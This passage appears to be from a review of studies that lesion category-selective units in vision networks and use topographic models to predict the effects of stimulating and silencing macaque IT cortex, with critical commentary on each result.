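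Neither task needed its particular filters. When Miao and Dobs retrained the network with the face filters kept silent, face recognition recovered fully. Both tasks recovered even when they kept all the face and object filters silent. Accuracy on a task declined only when the retraining left that task out. The immediate losses therefore overstate what each task requires, as they did in the VGG-19 experiments by Meyes and colleagues.

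In other runs, Miao and Dobs silenced the filters only at the start, so that retraining could bring them back into use. The object filters largely returned to their old role. The face filters did so more fully when the network had to relearn both tasks than when it relearned faces alone. Miao and Dobs suggest that competition between tasks pushes a network back towards its specialised filters.

It is less clear which filters supported face recognition after the network was retrained with its original face filters silenced. Removing the object filters from the recovered network hurt object recognition about as much as before, and Miao and Dobs infer that face recognition had not taken over those filters. That doesn't quite follow, since a filter could start to support face recognition while still supporting object recognition. Measuring accuracy on faces after removing the object filters would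 test this directly. Miao and Dobs acknowledge that they did not identify which units became face-selective after retraining, so the recovered network may rely on newly specialized units or on a more distributed representation.

### Face and scene units without labels

Dobs and colleagues trained their network with labels for which pictures were faces and whose faces they were. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, asked whether specialised units would appear without any labels. They trained AlexNet on ImageNet pictures with Barlow Twins, a self-supervised method that trains the network to give similar outputs for two distorted copies of a picture, while keeping the numbers in each output from duplicating one another.

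To find selective units, the researchers borrowed a procedure from brain imaging. They showed the network greyscale pictures of faces, bodies, scenes, written words and other objects, and called a unit face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to every other group. They did the same for bodies, scenes and words. In the first fully connected layer, 35.7% of units were selective for one of these four domains. In an untrained network, only 14.6% were, and their preferences were weaker and did not carry over to a second set of pictures.

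The network had no classifier, so Prince and colleagues froze it and trained one on its last hidden layer, with a penalty that kept most connections close to zero. Top-five accuracy over the 1,000 ImageNet classes was 61.5%. They then set all the face-selective units in all seven rectified layers to zero at once and measured the loss on each class. They repeated this for the other three domains.

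| Units removed | Classes among the worst affected |
|---|---|
| Face-selective | Dog breeds, "seat belt", "cradle" |
| Body-selective | Animals, clothing |
| Scene-selective | Places, large objects |
| Word-selective | Insects, "padlock", "wallet", "dust jacket" |

The ten classes that the face lesion impaired most lost an average of 53.2 points, while the scene lesion improved the same classes by 2.4 points. The other domains showed similar dissociations, and across all 1,000 classes the losses from the face and scene lesions had a correlation of −0.21. Prince and colleagues picked the worst classes on one set of pictures and measured the damage on another, so the large losses are not just a result of selecting chance extremes. Removing the same number of random units from each layer produced no meaningful differences between classes, which counters the bell-curve objection fairly well.

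Other classes were spared partly because silencing a unit that is already at zero changes nothing. The drop in accuracy on dogs is more informative, because the remaining units might have been enough to recognise them. On average, the more a class activated a group of units in the intact network, the more accuracy on that class fell when those units were silenced (r = −0.57). Activity therefore accounts for about a third of the variation in damage between classes.

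Silencing face units only in the first five layers also reduced the sixth layer's response to faces, much more than its response to other pictures. Prince and colleagues take this as evidence that units with similar preferences pass activity to one another along routes through the network. However, removing only the sixth layer's face units gave nearly the same relationship between activity and damage as removing face units from every layer.

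Both networks can lose one kind of recognition and keep another, but the deficits differ. In the supervised network, the lesion impaired the ability to name individual people. Prince and colleagues did not test whether their network could tell people apart, and ImageNet has no face class, so the evidence that their "face units" mattered came mostly from impaired recognition of dogs. The sizes of the losses are not comparable, because 53.2 points is an average over the ten worst-affected classes out of 1,000, while 62.1 points is the fall in overall accuracy on faces.

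The self-supervised experiment also chose its units more strictly. Dobs and colleagues selected filters by how much damage lesioning them caused, whereas Prince and colleagues selected units by their responses to pictures from outside ImageNet, and then found that lesioning those units caused damage. Selective units also appeared in a supervised AlexNet, so they seem to form with or without labels.

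### Turning a brain intervention into a model intervention

The selective units also respond like parts of the brain. Prince and colleagues used only their network's face units to predict activity in a face-selective area of human cortex. The predictions correlated with the measurements at 0.58, compared with 0.32 for a network trained only on faces. Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, found that face and scene units in self-supervised networks reproduce most of the known preferences of the matching brain areas, such as those for curved shapes or for large objects. These are comparisons of responses, though, and a model could match a brain area's responses without predicting the effects of disturbing that area.

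Monkey experiments that test whether visual tasks can be separated usually target inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the visual pathway. Rajalingham and DiCarlo (2019) temporarily silenced different patches of IT and found that each patch gave a different pattern of errors in object recognition, though nearby patches gave similar patterns.

Units in an ordinary network have no physical positions, so none can be described as close together. *Topographic Deep ANN Models Predict the Perceptual Effects of Direct IT Cortical Interventions* (Schrimpf, McGrath and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses topographic models, in which every unit has a fixed position on a flat sheet. The models are trained to classify pictures and to give neighbouring units similar responses, so units that respond most strongly to faces end up in patches, as such neurons do in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex.

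A "perturbation module" then converts the physical intervention into a change in each unit's activity. Schrimpf and colleagues built one for muscimol (a drug that silences neurons), one for suppression by light and one for electrical stimulation. For stimulation, the rule is

Δr(d) = min(r_base + γf, r_max) · exp(−d/λ)

where d is the unit's distance from the electrode, f is the number of pulses per second, γ converts pulses into extra firing, and λ sets how far the effect spreads, which increases with the current. The baseline r_base is 30 spikes per second and the ceiling r_max is 200. A strong stimulus that reaches the ceiling adds 200 at the electrode, about 74 at distance λ and 27 at twice that distance. (Taken literally, the formula adds 30 at the electrode even with no pulses, so it can only apply while the current is on.) After the change, the model uses its altered IT activity to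 make a choice in the monkey's task.

Schrimpf and colleagues used recordings of neurons to set these modules and did not fit them to behaviour. They tested the model on five findings from earlier monkey studies: the effects of the drug and of light on judging a face's sex, the effect of the drug on object recognition, and two effects of stimulation on face perception. The topographic model reproduced all five, while a model with its IT units placed at random on the sheet reproduced one.

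This probably happens because an injection or a current affects all the neurons nearby. If those neurons have similar preferences, the change pushes the choice in one direction, and if they don't, the effects tend to cancel. This may also be why the random lesions by Prince and colleagues did not selectively affect any class.

The model passed all five tests, but passing required only that the model show the central effect of a study, such as a drop in accuracy, not that the effect be the right size. The match also covers only objects in the half of the visual field opposite the treated side of the brain.

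### Predictions made before the experiment

Reproducing published results is easier than predicting new ones. In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2026), Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues used a topographic ResNet-18 to choose where to stimulate the brains of two macaques and which pictures to show the animals.

First they had to match electrodes to model units. They recorded each monkey's responses to 4,000 generated pictures, showed the same pictures to the model, and slid a virtual 64-electrode grid over the model's sheet to find where the model's responses best matched the monkey's. The match was loose, since across combinations of model and implant, the model explained at most 27% of the variance in one monkey's recordings and 19% in the other's.

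For each site, an image generator produced a series of seven images designed to drive the site increasingly strongly. A monkey saw one of the seven, then looked at either the first or last image in the series, whichever seemed more similar. The site was stimulated on a random half of the trials, which should shift choices towards the image designed to drive it most strongly. Mehrer and colleagues measured this shift as the change in the area under the curve of choices across the series.

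In the first experiment, sites with larger predicted effects tended to have larger actual effects, with correlations of 0.58 in one monkey and 0.53 in the other. But the model overestimated the effects, and the monkeys' choices did not shift significantly towards the preferred end overall. In the second experiment, which used one monkey, choices did shift (p = 0.043, one-sided test), but the model no longer predicted which sites would work best. Mehrer and colleagues report a correlation of 0.09 between predicted and actual effects in the paper's 2025 preprint.

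They attribute the second failure mainly to the declining signal from the implants, but the sample was also too small to confirm or overturn the first experiment. With nine sites and one result per site, a measured correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The two successes came from different sessions, and no single experiment showed both.

The model can also be used to guess what a subject sees during stimulation. When Mehrer and colleagues stimulated the model's face-selective patch and converted the altered activity back into a picture, a cat's tail turned into a second face. A patient with electrodes over a face-selective area once reported a strikingly similar effect, with illusory faces appearing on whatever he looked at. But the pictures depict the model's activity, and the monkeys could not confirm that they saw anything like them.

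Mehrer and colleagues did not test whether the model's spatial layout is needed for choosing sites. A matching ResNet-18 without the spatial training predicted one monkey's recordings about equally well, so the layout did not improve predictions of ordinary responses. The researchers also did not stimulate random sites with random picture series, which might have shifted the monkeys' choices just as much. They have since removed the implants from both animals, so these tests will need new implants.
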